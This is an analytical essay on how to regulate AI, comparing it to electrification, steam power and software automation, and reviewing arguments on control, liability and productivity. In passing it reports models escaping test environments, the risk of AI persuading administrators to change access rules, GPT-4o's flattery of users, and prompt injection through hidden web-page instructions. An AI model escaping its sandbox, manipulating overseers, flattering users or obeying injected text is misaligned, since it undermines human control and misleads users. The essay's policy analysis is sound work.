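People who compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies want governments to regulate it mainly at the point of use, and they expect governments to have time to learn how. Their main historical evidence is the electrification of American factories, which took about forty years to show up in productivity.

### Electric motors in factories

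Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in New York in 1882. Electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, and they reached about half only around 1920. The economist Paul David used this history in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why productivity was then hardly rising even though firms were buying computers.

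The design of steam-powered factories helps explain the delay. One large engine turned a shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried the motion to machines on several floors. Owners who switched to electricity often replaced the engine with one big motor and kept the shaft and belts. This saved some fuel, but running a single machine still required turning the whole shaft, and the machines still had to stand where a belt could reach them.

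The larger gain came when firms gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put the factory on one floor, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this usually meant a new building, and an owner whose old mill still made money had little reason to pull it down. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that firms also had to work out the new methods by experiment, across many industries. Workers in the redesigned factories had more autonomy, so firms had to hire and train differently.

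Firms may not need forty years to benefit from AI, since they can buy access to a model in an afternoon without putting up a building. They still have to reorganise their work, which could take a long time. David's history is about electricity's benefits, but the dangers arrived much sooner. High-voltage street wires were killing people in New York by the late 1880s, and insurers and engineers agreed on a national wiring code in 1897, when few factories had electric motors. A bare wire could kill someone without anyone reorganising a factory, so slow economic gains don't imply slow harm.

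### How Narayanan and Kapoor reach their conclusion

Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay in April 2025. They use "normal technology" to describe AI today, to predict its foreseeable future, and to recommend that people treat it as a tool they can and should control. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They leave out military AI, a large omission because much of the nuclear comparison concerns rivalry between states.

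The argument starts by dividing the path from a laboratory result to a social effect into stages. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each stage. The last column of the table below draws on the essay.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of a method | Large language models | Computing costs, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
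| Product development | An AI code editor | Making a capable model reliable enough to use |
| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps with AI | Habits, and the time it takes to learn a tool |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Changes to firms, social norms and laws |

Product development is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. DeepMind's program AlphaZero played chess against itself and became better than any human within hours, and the games it lost did no harm. Developers of self-driving cars relied on a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data, but it took over two decades because a mistake on the road can kill. Much business knowledge is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the process in each industry or even each firm.

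Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that economic effects would be gradual even if AI research became arbitrarily fast. Their argument is therefore more robust than one that relies on AI progress stalling, and impressive new models are not by themselves evidence against it.

They expect adoption to be slowest where errors can hurt people. In earlier work, they and their colleagues collected about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, partly because complex models are hard to test. As a cautionary example, they cite a tool sold by the medical software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its successes in testing included cases that doctors had already spotted. In hospitals,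 it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and raised a very large number of false alarms.

The sepsis tool doesn't fit the case for slow adoption well, though, because many hospitals were already using it when outside researchers showed how badly it performed. Caution in medicine seems to depend on whether a regulator or buyer insists on independent tests before a tool is used, and neither did so in this case.

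The essay also explains why AI can score very well on tests without changing a profession. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% of American bar exam takers. But the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models retrieve well, and is a poor measure of the ability to prepare a court filing, which has no single correct answer. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is a general pattern, because the tasks that are easiest to mark tend to be the least like professional work. They would rather developers build a product and try it out with professionals.

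Radiology supports this view. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists unnecessary, but has since withdrawn the forecast. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and according to Prospect it has 55% more radiologists than when he made the prediction. The point about tests is less reassuring for cyberattacks, because an attacker can see at once whether a break-in worked and doesn't need a client's trust to try again.

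### Control by ordinary engineering

Narayanan and Kapoor think we should worry about an AI system's power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, rather than its intelligence. Modern humans have much the same brains as their ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools and knowledge. On this view, a very capable AI system becomes dangerous only if it gains power. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could stop it from gaining power, so they try to make sure it has good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus instead on limiting what the system can do.

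Engineers already have many ways to do this. They can give a program access only to the files and tools it needs, a principle known as least privilege. They can make its actions reversible, or install circuit breakers like those that regulators required on stock exchanges after the Flash Crash of 2010. Auditors can check the system before and during use, and monitoring software can alert a person when something looks wrong. The essay is sceptical of making a person approve every action, because either the person starts approving everything without looking or the company loses business to a competitor that skips the step.

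This argument depends partly on how much AI can influence the people in charge. The essay predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Experiments could refute both predictions. The one about persuasion matters more for safety, because an access rule gives little protection if the system can persuade the administrator to change it.

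Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system pursues something its developers never intended, as the most speculative risk they discuss. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. That is how careful organisations adopt technology, but this check protects people only from systems that have to earn a customer's trust. Models at several large AI companies escaped their test environments before the check could apply.

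### What "normal" means

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* in response to the many readers who took "normal" to mean that AI was minor or that its progress was about to stop. They point out that the original essay compares AI to electricity in its second sentence, and that their expectations about jobs are on the aggressive side by the standards of economists who study the question. They write that "AI as Technology" would have been a more accurate title but would not have signalled their opposition to treating AI as an exception.

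Normal technologies can also surprise people. The guide mentions AI companions and the delusions that some users develop when a chatbot keeps agreeing with them, both of which surprised most observers. Many people had also expected AI to manipulate elections, which had not happened by the time of the guide. Because of such errors, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments unable to predict AI's effects should prepare to respond quickly to unexpected ones.

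The guide also distinguishes deployment from diffusion. A company can make a new capability available to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. The guide concedes that instant availability has probably made diffusion slightly faster than it was for the internet, when people had to wait for computers to become cheaper.

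Its most useful clarification is that the economic and safety arguments are largely independent. The economic argument is that better models won't remove the obstacles in firms, laws and habits. The safety argument is that people can control AI without first solving the problem of giving it good values. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

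Even sympathetic readers see problems with the word "normal". The writer in Prospect objects that it implies AI will misbehave in ways people have seen before, and gives as a counterexample a day in May 2025 when Elon Musk's chatbot Grok went wrong in most of its answers. A reviewer in Jotwell expects the label to be misread, and adds that the argument does not extend to laws on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes. Companies that quote it against such laws are misusing it.

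### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise often fails when a government doesn't know whether AI is normal technology or an approaching superintelligence, because the same policy can reduce one danger and increase the other. Wider access to powerful models keeps power from concentrating and helps defenders, but it would make a system that had escaped human control harder to contain. They also refuse to settle the matter with probabilities, because nobody has a record of AI catastrophes like the millions of past car accidents that insurers use to estimate risk. They suggest choosing policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

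Their first recommendation is for governments to fund research on how criminals actually use AI, require reports of failures, and tell researchers which evidence would change a policy. One useful kind is evidence of marginal risk, meaning the risk a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, gave a related reason for waiting. He worries that early rules could commit a country to the wrong problem, such as rogue AI when the real danger is concentrated power, or to the wrong tool, such as regulating models by their compute when it would be better to regulate companies. This is a reasonable fear, but waiting also limits a country's later choices, because companies become richer and harder to regulate, and users come to depend on products that nobody has checked.

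The second recommendation is resilience, which limits the damage from misuse and failures wherever they occur. Some resilience policies, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, would help whatever AI turns out to be. Others, including open-weight releases, competition between developers and dividing authority among several regulators, would help only if people can control AI. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this second group cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course. That safeguard is weak for open-weight models, because a government that bans new releases still cannot recall earlier ones.

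Some people who focus mainly on competition between countries also support resilience. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND perspective, treats resilience and risk management as core elements of a competitive national AI strategy.

Each sector's existing authorities would still handle day-to-day regulation. The Spectator Australia defends this approach by comparing AI to electricity, which governments regulated industry by industry without creating a Department of Electricity. The United States took the opposite approach to nuclear energy in 1946, when it gave a single Atomic Energy Commission authority over both military and civilian uses. The commission had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate its safety, and Congress abolished it in 1974. Its history illustrates the risk of giving a regulator conflicting duties at least as much as the risk of relying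 on a single regulator.

Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of sector regulation. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously, published safety data and became the leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and shut down, while Uber sold its self-driving unit after safety failures. Social media went much worse. When a car hits someone, people know which company to blame, but researchers still argue about how much harm recommendation algorithms cause, so neither customers nor regulators put much pressure on social media companies. Some uses of AI will probably resemble social media in this respect, and sector regulation will work least well for them.

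The approach includes rules that speed up adoption. A US law passed in 2000 made electronic signatures valid, which helped online commerce grow, and clear rules for small drones in 2016 similarly helped drone use grow. But Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of rules that label a whole field such as insurance "high-risk", because the same insurer might use AI both to refuse claims and to scan forms, which carry different risks.

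They reject nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, chip export controls and bans on open-weight models. They argue that such policies are hard to enforce because the necessary knowledge is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also argue that the policies create new dangers. If a few companies supply every model, those companies gain power, and one flaw can affect thousands of products at once, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Outside researchers would lose the access they need to study safety. A country that had relied on keeping models scarce would be badly prepared if someone stole the weights.

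People who see AI as a general-purpose technology would handle misuse with defenses outside the model. In phishing, for example, criminals use deceptive emails to steal passwords. A model often cannot distinguish a thief's request for a persuasive email from a marketer's, but email filters and browser warnings can catch the attack later, whoever wrote the message.

Biology fits this scheme less well. The defences they recommend there include restricting access to dangerous materials and, in later work, screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures are sensible, but they are a form of nonproliferation, because they work by keeping dangerous materials out of the wrong hands. They have a similar weakness to a rule about models, since one careless supplier can defeat them. So they object to using nonproliferation to control AI models, but depend on it in biology.

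### The pace of release

Under this approach, a developer can usually release a model without permission, but somebody who wants to use it for something dangerous may face a delay. A hospital may have to wait for a medical device regulator, and an airline has to meet existing safety standards, while a marketing department can start the same day. The public benefits early from harmless uses, and each regulator examines a specific use that it understands.

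The delay doesn't apply to people who ignore the rules. Someone can download a model and use it to attack a power company without the energy regulator's approval, so the approach protects the company only if its defences are ready. This is a reason to give defenders early access, and Narayanan and Kapoor now partly accept it. They regard voluntary evaluation before release as a mild intervention that could, if done well, give defenders more time. They oppose requiring approval for every new model and, even more strongly, banning the publication of weights.

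### What the Industrial Revolution adds

Even a slow transformation can be hard on the people who live through it, as the Industrial Revolution was, although people often use the comparison with earlier technologies to calm fears about AI. Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' Pause*, estimated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention the overcrowded cities and harsh working conditions, and the rise of socialism in response.

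It also needed new institutions, some of which resembled the licensing that the comparison is supposed to make unnecessary. Steamboat boilers in the United States kept exploding despite a weak federal law of 1838, so in 1852 Congress required inspectors to test boilers and license pilots and engineers. People who cite this history against all licensing of AI leave out that steam power, a normal technology, was subject to both licensing and compulsory inspection.

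Amodei expects AI to change the whole policy landscape, as nuclear weapons changed geopolitics and the Industrial Revolution changed society. Because legislation moves slowly, he fears that AI could go from an amusing toy to something extraordinarily powerful in the years Congress needs to act. With steamboats, for example, Congress took fourteen years to follow its weak law with an effective one.

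Industrialisation also brought new weapons, and Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, thinks this history shows what governments should regulate. In a conversation excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AGI*, he said that a nuclear bomb is a self-contained device with an obvious offensive purpose, whereas the Industrial Revolution was not a single machine. He argued in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (March 2026) that governments should regulate destructive uses of AI and leave the general technology alone. He was responding to the American government's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Patel also thinks AI inherently favours mass surveillance. If he is right, an office with the power to approve models would be dangerous under a government that wanted to watch its citizens.

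The history of chemical weapons partly supports his argument. Governments banned the use of poison gas in war in 1925 and kept their chemical industries. But the ban did not include inspections, and states went on making the weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the weapons themselves. To enforce it, inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants and governments control trade in certain ingredients. A rule against a destructive use may therefore need checks further up the supply chain. For AI, that might mean checking models that are unusually good at designing pathogens, which would bring Patel closer to the licensing he wants to avoid.

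### The dispute with Derek Thompson

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepts the economic half of the argument and calls Narayanan and Kapoor's essay one of the best pieces of writing about AI. When he wrote in May 2026, US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and even radiologists' wages were rising. He also agrees that bubbles, monopolies and a chaotic early period of poor safety are normal for a new technology.

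Thompson doesn't accept that a technology with ordinary economic effects must have ordinary dangers. Cars changed the world, he writes, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". The source for the rest of his reasoning is the Knight First Amendment Institute, which published Kapoor and Narayanan's reply. Thompson argues that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers did not expect, for instance in cyberattack and biology, so a government that waits for harm to appear may act too late. He concludes that this justifies "extraordinary" regulation to keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous, though he does not say exactly which rules he wants.

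Thompson went further in an interview with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saying that the nuclear analogy clearly implies that private companies should not control the technology. Clark answered that Anthropic had worked for years with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, to test its models on nuclear technology. Such cooperation works well for dangers that a government agency already understands, but it is less helpful for abilities that nobody expected, which are the ones that worry Thompson.

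In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that AI creates real risks of misuse, and they point out that attackers can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and the forty years it took for the electric motor to be adopted are not relevant to it. They reject Thompson's argument that a new danger justifies restrictions on the companies that build the models.

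Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who do not cause those harms, and bypasses normal lawmaking. By these tests, an executive order blocking a model's release because criminals might misuse it would be very extraordinary. A licensing law that Congress debated and passed would be less so, although it would still act before any harm occurred and restrict the model's developer. They regard export controls on chips as fairly modest.

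Their main practical objection is that restrictions on frontier models gain too little time. They estimate that open-weight models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to keep a dangerous ability scarce would therefore have to restrict open-weight models too, and then access to capable models over the internet. It would have to impose similar restrictions on the next powerful digital technology. They point out that the American government once treated encryption software as a dangerous export and investigated a programmer for releasing it. Courts and the executive branch later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

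Kapoor and Narayanan draw their alternative from the history of computer security. Programs called fuzzers feed software vast numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks it, and they have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, yet they became mainly a tool for defenders, who know their own systems best. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the transition was painful. Teenagers brought down major websites before defences improved, and schools, hospitals and power grids are now at risk again.

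Fuzzers are a weaker precedent if a model can also turn a flaw it finds into a working attack, because someone using a fuzzer usually still needed the skill to do that. Defenders also gain less in biology than in software, because nobody can quickly fix the human body's vulnerabilities.

Kapoor and Narayanan themselves raise a harder problem for their position. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, which the federal government has been bad at providing. Even policies that both sides support, such as transparency rules and legal protection for safety researchers, had produced no concrete federal action when Kapoor and Narayanan wrote. It is unfair to assume a competent government when judging resilience but the actual government when judging nonproliferation. Thompson's side has a similar problem, because nobody can work out the downsides of restrictions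 that he has not specified.

Another critic, the blogger oliviahelens, also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market, but objects to the leap from gradual effects to the conclusion that AI is normal. A critic can reject the comparison and still oppose restrictions. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger's post, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be correct, because avoiding slowing down defenders is more urgent if the technology is abnormal.

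The remaining disagreement between Thompson and his opponents is largely about how much a few extra months would help defenders, which depends on the defender. A company that makes a web browser can fix a flaw in days, so a short head start before a model's release could prevent most of the damage to its users. A rural hospital with ten-year-old equipment may not be able to fix one within a year. Neither a brief restriction on the model nor free access to it would protect that hospital unless somebody also paid to replace the equipment.

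## The case for treating AI as automation of existing software and tasks

People call AI automation for different reasons. Many software engineers and investors admire the technology and see it as the next stage of computing, already covered by existing law. Critics such as the linguist Emily Bender use the word to challenge the industry's claims and to ask who is responsible for mistakes. Economists use it because treating AI as automation lets them estimate its economic value. All of them assume that an AI system does work that people or older programs used to do, and that a person or firm chose to hand that work over. If so, the law should focus on the work and on whoever handed it over.

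### The next stage of computing

In *From Typewriters to Transformers*, Steven Sinofsky, a former head of Windows at Microsoft, calls AI the next layer of abstraction, a tool that hides the steps beneath it so people can focus on something else. When he started college in 1983, teachers worried that students who drafted on word processors would never learn to write. His university had also stopped requiring computer science students to take electrical engineering, and some people argued that these graduates would never understand computers. He thinks both fears were misplaced. People lost some old skills with each new tool, but they could do far more than before.

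One of his readers objected that a typewriter is reliable and AI is not. This is a serious difference, because an abstraction works only if the layer underneath behaves the same way every time. A programmer can ignore transistors because the chip adds correctly billions of times in a row. But a lawyer whose model sometimes invents precedents still needs much of the old skill, including knowledge of case law, to use it safely.

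Sinofsky's legal argument starts from the point that AI is hard to define. His *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* attacked the order that President Biden signed in 2023, whose definition of AI would cover a 1981 spreadsheet that gave advice on buying and selling shares. He imagined a 1970s government that feared big databases and limited their size for everyone except IBM, which helped write the rules. This is a good objection to a law that covers everything called AI, but it is weaker against rules for frontier models. The order's main reporting duties applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so they would not have covered the spreadsheet.

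Konstantine Arkoudas, in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, asks lawmakers to regulate problems rather than technologies. The law punishes people who kill with knives but lets anyone make a knife. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already oversees critical software in reactors, the Federal Aviation Administration in aircraft, and the Food and Drug Administration in medical devices. Arkoudas argues that a single regulator for all important code would be unworkable, and that a single regulator for AI would be no better. He adds that ordinary software errors have done vastly more damage than AI. But ordinary software has been in use for decades across most of the economy, so we can't infer much from total damage about which is riskier per use.

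Sinofsky's aviation example also supports more regulation than he seems to want. The guidelines he cites, DO-178C, cover how engineers develop aircraft software, and regulators review the evidence before the aircraft may carry passengers. Pixel Envy's *On Steven Sinofsky's Post on Regulating A.I* quotes a similar reply from the writer Ian Betteridge, who says that hardly any field of research outside the humanities is completely unregulated and that a physicist needs a permit to run an experimental reactor.

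*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) makes the legal version of this argument. Dickinson thinks societies marvel at a new technology, then fear it, and then pass brittle laws that protect the largest firms. For example, the small network Bluesky withdrew from Mississippi after the state required social media platforms to check users' ages. Because "fraud is still fraud", Dickinson would rely on tort, contract and criminal law, which judges can extend case by case.

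Both he and Arkoudas cite a history of foolish alarms, such as some people's belief that a train passenger's body would melt at 50 miles an hour. But trains did kill people in other ways. In 1889 runaway carriages collided with another train near Armagh in Ireland, killing about 80 people, and Parliament then made continuous brakes compulsory on passenger trains. General law had not been enough to make railway companies fit them.

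### "Automation" as a critic's word

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025), also use the word "automation", but they start from the opposite view. According to onfocus' *Opening remarks on AI in the workplace* (2024), Bender calls AI a marketing term that makes some kinds of automation sound magical and helps companies avoid accountability. In a passage Willison (2023) quotes, she proposes replacing "AI" with "automation" and asking what a company is automating, why, how well it works, who benefits, who gets hurt, who is accountable and which regulations already apply.

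Describing an AI product as automation changes the questions people ask about it. Suppose a hospital buys an "AI nurse". Described as automation, it is a program that phones patients after surgery and asks them scripted questions, and the hospital wants it because it costs less than a nurse. It is then natural to ask how many infections the program misses compared with the nurse, and whether the hospital or the vendor pays when it misses one. Tech Policy Press' *We need to talk about how we talk about AI* argues that human-like language encourages people to trust a system too much and hides those responsible for it. Sinofsky agrees with the critics at least on this point, and titled an August 2026 post "Armageddon by Anthropomorphism".

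Bender and Hanna don't oppose all automation. Creative Good, a newsletter that summarises their book, says they approve of automated blood-pressure measurement, for example, but share the Luddites' objection to systems that exploit workers and deliver shoddy products. *What's Really Artificial About AI is AI Itself*, an In These Times article on the book, describes AI as "Taylorism for the twenty-first century", after Frederick Taylor, who broke factory work into timed steps that managers could control.

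The critics and the investors therefore both use the word "automation" but support different policies. Investors say the law already assigns responsibility, while Bender told Congress that nobody was accountable for the synthetic text and images then entering circulation. New evidence could undermine the book's scepticism about what AI can do more easily than its questions about accountability. Even if AI works well, someone still has to be responsible for the missed infection.

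### The economists' calculation

Economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks. For each task, a firm uses a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. When machines take over a task, some workers lose part of their job, but costs fall, which can raise demand for the remaining work. People may also find new tasks to do.

If nothing but costs changes, the gain for the whole economy is roughly the share of tasks affected times the average cost saving. An industry that makes up 2% of the economy and cuts its costs by 10% adds about 0.2% to productivity. Daron Acemoglu applied this rule in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024):

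1. AI could do or speed up tasks that make up about 20% of the US economy.
2. Firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years, a figure that he took from a study of computer vision. That leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. Early experiments with chatbots suggested an average saving of 27% on labour. Because labour is a little over half the cost of these tasks, the total saving is about 14.4%.
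4. Multiplying 0.046 by 0.144 gives 0.0066, so productivity would rise by about 0.66% over the whole decade.

Acemoglu thought even this estimate was too high because the experiments had used easy-to-learn tasks, so he lowered it to 0.53%.

His estimate is now out of date because its inputs describe the AI of 2023. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) put other published figures into the same formula and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times his result. Economists at the OECD (2024) got between 0.25 and 0.6 points a year. Anthropic (2025) used its model Claude to estimate how long the work in a sample of users' conversations would have taken without AI, and concluded that current models could add 1.8 points a year to labour productivity, a somewhat different measure. In January 2026 the company cut that to roughly 1 point to allow for tasks at which Claude fails.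 Anthropic has a reason to prefer high numbers because it sells AI, but the correction is useful because a fast answer saves little time if someone has to redo the work.

The later estimates raise the share of tasks AI affects or the saving on each task. They keep Acemoglu's assumption that the set of existing tasks stays the same, which limits how large the result can be. If AI did all the labour in every task Acemoglu counts as exposed to it, at no cost, the formula would give a one-off gain of about 11%, though it is accurate only for small changes. A much larger gain would require AI to do far more existing tasks, or people to use it for things nobody does today.

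New tasks have mattered a great deal in the past. David Autor and colleagues found, in *New Frontiers*, that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Two supporters of the software comparison expect AI to create new tasks too. Evans, in *AI, tools and transformation*, predicts that firms will first use AI to do their existing work faster, with more trouble than they expect, but says the important part of every earlier shift was what "wasn't even possible before". Sinofsky (2026), in *Death of Software. Nah*, also expects new tools that do new things. The calculation leaves out such tasks. Acemoglu warned that some of them could be harmful, such as manipulating people online.

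This assumption matters for law as well as for growth, because sector rules cover the tasks that existed when legislators wrote them. Lending law still applies to a bank that automates lending. Much less existing law applies to a company that offers an AI companion to lonely teenagers, because no profession did that work before.

Bender raises another difficulty on the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, asking whether people are still doing the same thing once they have automated a task. A doctor writing up a patient's visit, for example, also thinks the case through. If software writes the note instead, the formula counts that as a saving, even if the doctor understands the patient less well.

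### Where learned models differ from written software

A bank's program might refuse a loan when the applicant's debts exceed 40% of income. The bank writes the rule down, a programmer turns it into a line of code, and a tester tries applicants at 39%, 40% and 41%. If the program refuses the applicant at 39%, someone can find the faulty line, correct it and run the tests again. Engineers who follow DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, must also link each requirement to the code that carries it out and to a test. For the most critical functions, they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

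A language model contains no such line. Its developers write only a fairly short program for running it and another for training it, and nobody can point to the weight that stands for 40%. Checking that tests have covered all the code is important in aviation, but it is of little use for a language model, because much the same multiplications run whatever the user types. Developers can state an aim, such as honesty, but they can't work out from it how the model will answer a given question. They discover the model's abilities by trying it after training, and users discover more after release.

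Arkoudas dislikes the word "learning" for this process because a model's weights stay fixed once training ends. He is right about most models in use, and this supports the automation comparison because a firm can test one version and keep using it. But fixed weights don't provide a specification to test against, so the firm knows only how the model behaved on the cases it tried.

Two failures show how repairing an AI model differs from repairing ordinary software. In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Engineers found that a program had tried to read a 21st value when it had received only 20, and they could correct that specific error. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users to an absurd degree. Formal tests before release had looked good, although some staff who tried the model thought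 it seemed slightly off. OpenAI could not fix the problem by correcting one line of code. It restored the older version within days and later named several changes in training that had probably combined to cause the flattery.

Removing a dangerous ability from a model is harder still. A programmer can delete a function from ordinary software, but in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that nobody can remove such an ability from a model without losing something useful, because repairing software and attacking it take the same knowledge. Similarly, a doctor who learns to treat poisoning also learns how to poison someone.

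Some security flaws that engineers know how to fix in ordinary software also remain unsolved in language models. Attackers used to break into databases by typing commands into a box meant for a name. Programmers largely solved this by keeping commands separate from data. A language model receives both as one stream of text, so it can follow instructions hidden in a web page. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in 2025 that this weakness may never be completely fixed, and advised designers to limit the damage instead.

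The comparison does hold when a model has a narrow task and limited access. A product includes a good deal of ordinary software around the model, which engineers can specify and test, and this software can enforce the access limits that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The bank could use a model only to find the income figure in an applicant's documents, and leave the 40% rule in ordinary code. The worst likely error is then a misread number, and the bank can measure how often that happens by comparing the model's readings with its staff's. The comparison fits much less well when a company gives the model a broad goal and wide access.

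### Liability, sector rules and protection at work

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and would benefit from light rules, has worked out the corresponding policy in some detail. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, argues that the law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer but has no special rules for making hammers. Likewise, developers of the basic internet protocols needed no permission, while people who broke the law online were still liable. Perault accepts that prosecutors may need technical training to bring cases involving AI. a16z's *A guide to crafting a liability regime* adds the familiar objection that compliance costs weigh most on small firms.

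Under this policy, the deployer (whoever puts the system to use) is responsible for the result as if an employee had done the work. In a small Canadian case, for example, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate him under the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation.

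The hammer is a poor argument for exempting AI developers from liability, though. If the head flies off in normal use and injures someone, product liability law lets the victim sue the manufacturer. The reason for that rule also applies to AI, since liability prevents the most harm when it falls on someone who can prevent it. A clinic can choose where to use a model and have a doctor check the output, but it can't inspect the training data or retrain the model. Making clinics pay for all the harm would make them cautious, but it would give developers only an indirect reason to fix defects, through lost sales or contracts that shift the cost back.

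Liability also does little against a criminal whom the police can't find, or a small firm that causes more damage than it can pay for. The investors seem to accept part of this. a16z's *A roadmap for federal AI legislation* begins with punishing harmful uses, but also calls for protection against catastrophic cyber risks and a national standard for transparency about models.

The hardest case for the view that existing law suffices involves ordinary software. From 1999, faulty accounts from a computer system called Horizon made it look as if people who ran British post offices were stealing, and courts convicted more than 900 of them. English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone showed otherwise, which the accused had no realistic way to do. Existing law thus helped to convict innocent people by putting the burden of proof on those who knew least about the system.

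Existing sector rules work better where a profession is already held responsible for its decisions. In a discussion under his 2023 post *Software As Part of Everything Is Regulated…As Part of Everything*, Sinofsky described a hospital system that suggests treatment from emergency scans. The hospital records the opinions of two doctors, uses the software to confirm them, and holds the physician accountable. This depends on the doctors still examining the scans, which becomes harder to ensure as the software improves.

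The critics would add protections for workers. American screenwriters won some in 2023 after a long strike. Under their contract, studios can't require a writer to use AI and must disclose when material they give a writer was generated by AI. The contract doesn't limit what AI companies may build. Acemoglu and other economists have also criticised the American tax system for taxing labour more heavily than equipment and software, which can make it profitable to replace a worker with a machine that is no better.

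### Over-reliance and lost skill

People who treat AI as automation can draw on decades of research into how automation fails. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about process plants and aircraft, describes the central problem. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. But people struggle to pay attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Their skills also decline without practice, yet they have to take over in unusual and difficult situations. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may require the greatest investment in training people.

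Both problems have appeared in medicine. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Even very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%. Researchers call this automation bias. A Polish study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it for other patients. The share in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

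Several safeguards follow fairly directly. A clinic can have the doctor record an opinion before seeing the software's. It can also schedule regular work without the tool, much as Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Airport scanners occasionally show staff a fake image of a weapon to keep them alert and measure how many they miss, and an employer could plant known errors in a model's output in the same way. All of these safeguards take staff time, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive, so a firm under competitive pressure will tend to drop them unless a regulator or insurer requires them.

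### Release one task at a time

On this view, nobody has to decide when AI in general is safe enough. Researchers develop whatever they like, and each firm starts using a system once it has checked that system on a particular task. In a16z's *What counts as an AI startup*, the investor Guido Appenzeller says regulation usually makes sense once a product reaches the market. In *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a16z says governments should leave development alone at least until they understand the marginal risk better.

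The number of tests an AI system needs depends on how rare its errors must be. If a firm tests a system on 3,000 cases and finds no serious error, it can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below one in a thousand. That is enough for sorting invoices. For an error that could kill someone, the firm might want a limit of one in a million, which takes three million tests without a serious error. The calculation also assumes that real cases resemble the test cases, and an attacker will look for ones that don't.

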